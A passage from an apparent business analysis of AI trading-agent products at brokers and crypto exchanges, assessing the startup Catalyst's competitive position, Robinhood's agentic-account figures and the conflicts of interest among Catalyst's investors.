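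| Gemini | Agentic Trading | April | AI models connect to accounts at the crypto exchange |
| Liquid | Co-Invest | 26 May | The user trades inside ChatGPT or Claude |
| Robinhood | Agentic Trading | 27 May | Customers connect their own agents, with an in-app version announced on 29 September |
| Coinbase | Coinbase for Agents | 11 June | The user limits trade size and spending |
| SoFi | Composer | Late June | The customer sets rules and can backtest them |

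The broker eToro also lets customers connect agents, and the crypto exchange Kraken has said it will build its next app around them. Y Combinator's listings include two younger startups with similar products. AnyAlpha, which has two employees, turns a user's trading idea into an agent, starting with prediction markets. Volaren, which has four, connects to a customer's existing bank and brokerage accounts and places trades from there. A small team can now build a product that sounds much like Catalyst's, so the idea alone gives Catalyst's investors little protection from competitors.

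Robinhood's position is by far the best documented. It has roughly 29 million customers, according to Roberts, and the 150,000 who had opened agentic accounts by late September were about 0.5% of them. No newer count was public by early December. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors in late October that agentic accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. That is about $1,700 per account, or less if the number of accounts had grown since September.

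Customers have to move money into these accounts deliberately, so the total reflects real interest, but it is only 0.06% of the assets on Robinhood's platform. If Robinhood earns 0.9% of the accounts' assets a year from trading, as it does across the platform, they bring in a little over $2 million in annual revenue. At ten times that rate, they would bring in about $22 million. Tenev said use was growing faster as Robinhood added features, but Catalyst's investors are betting on a market that is still small for the company with the most customers.

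A newcomer's best opportunity is to offer access to several markets through one agent. Robinhood's agents couldn't have placed the corn farmer's hedge in November, but an agent that works with many brokers could have sent her order to one that offers corn futures, or compared the cost of a trade across venues.

Liquid's founder, Franklyn Wang, told The Block in May that brokers that earn money from payment for order flow and interest want customers to stay inside their apps. He also pointed out that Robinhood let outside software trade only crypto. The day after his interview appeared, Robinhood opened share trading to outside agents. He may still be right about the incentives, but an established company can copy a useful feature quickly.

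Robinhood, Coinbase and SoFi also have the licences and systems to hold customers' money. Catalyst would have to obtain these or rely on partners, who could raise their prices, restrict its access or launch a competing agent. Catalyst's independence from any one broker helps users only if it has enough partners to choose between and doesn't favour whichever pays it most. The 1.25 million paying subscribers in the earlier example are more than eight times the number of agentic accounts Robinhood had in September. Catalyst seems unlikely to reach that many unless its agents do something that established companies can't easily copy.

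### Investors with other interests in the trades

Coinbase owns part of Catalyst but also competes with it, and Jump Trading could profit from trading against Catalyst's users. AntiFund has invested in both Catalyst and Liquid. These overlaps make the investments harder to interpret. Jump or Coinbase might buy a small stake to learn about a new kind of customer, even if it doubted the shares would return ten times their price.

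Neither company is known to have any arrangement with Catalyst beyond its shares, but users would have good reason to want clear answers to these questions before they deposit money:

- **Where do the orders go?** Catalyst should name every firm and exchange that fills them, and give each one's share of the total.
- **Does a shareholder trade against users?** If so, users should be able to see how its prices compare with the best available elsewhere at the same moment.
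- **Who pays Catalyst?** The answer should cover payments per order, shared fees, discounts and any reward for reaching a target volume.
- **Can the agent choose a competitor?** If Coinbase charges more than another exchange for the same trade, the agent should be free to use the cheaper one.
- **Who can see users' plans?** An instruction to buy if ETH falls to $2,850 would be valuable to a trading firm before the price gets there, especially if thousands of users have given the same one. Catalyst should state whether any investor can see theses, waiting orders or positions, including in totals that leave out names.
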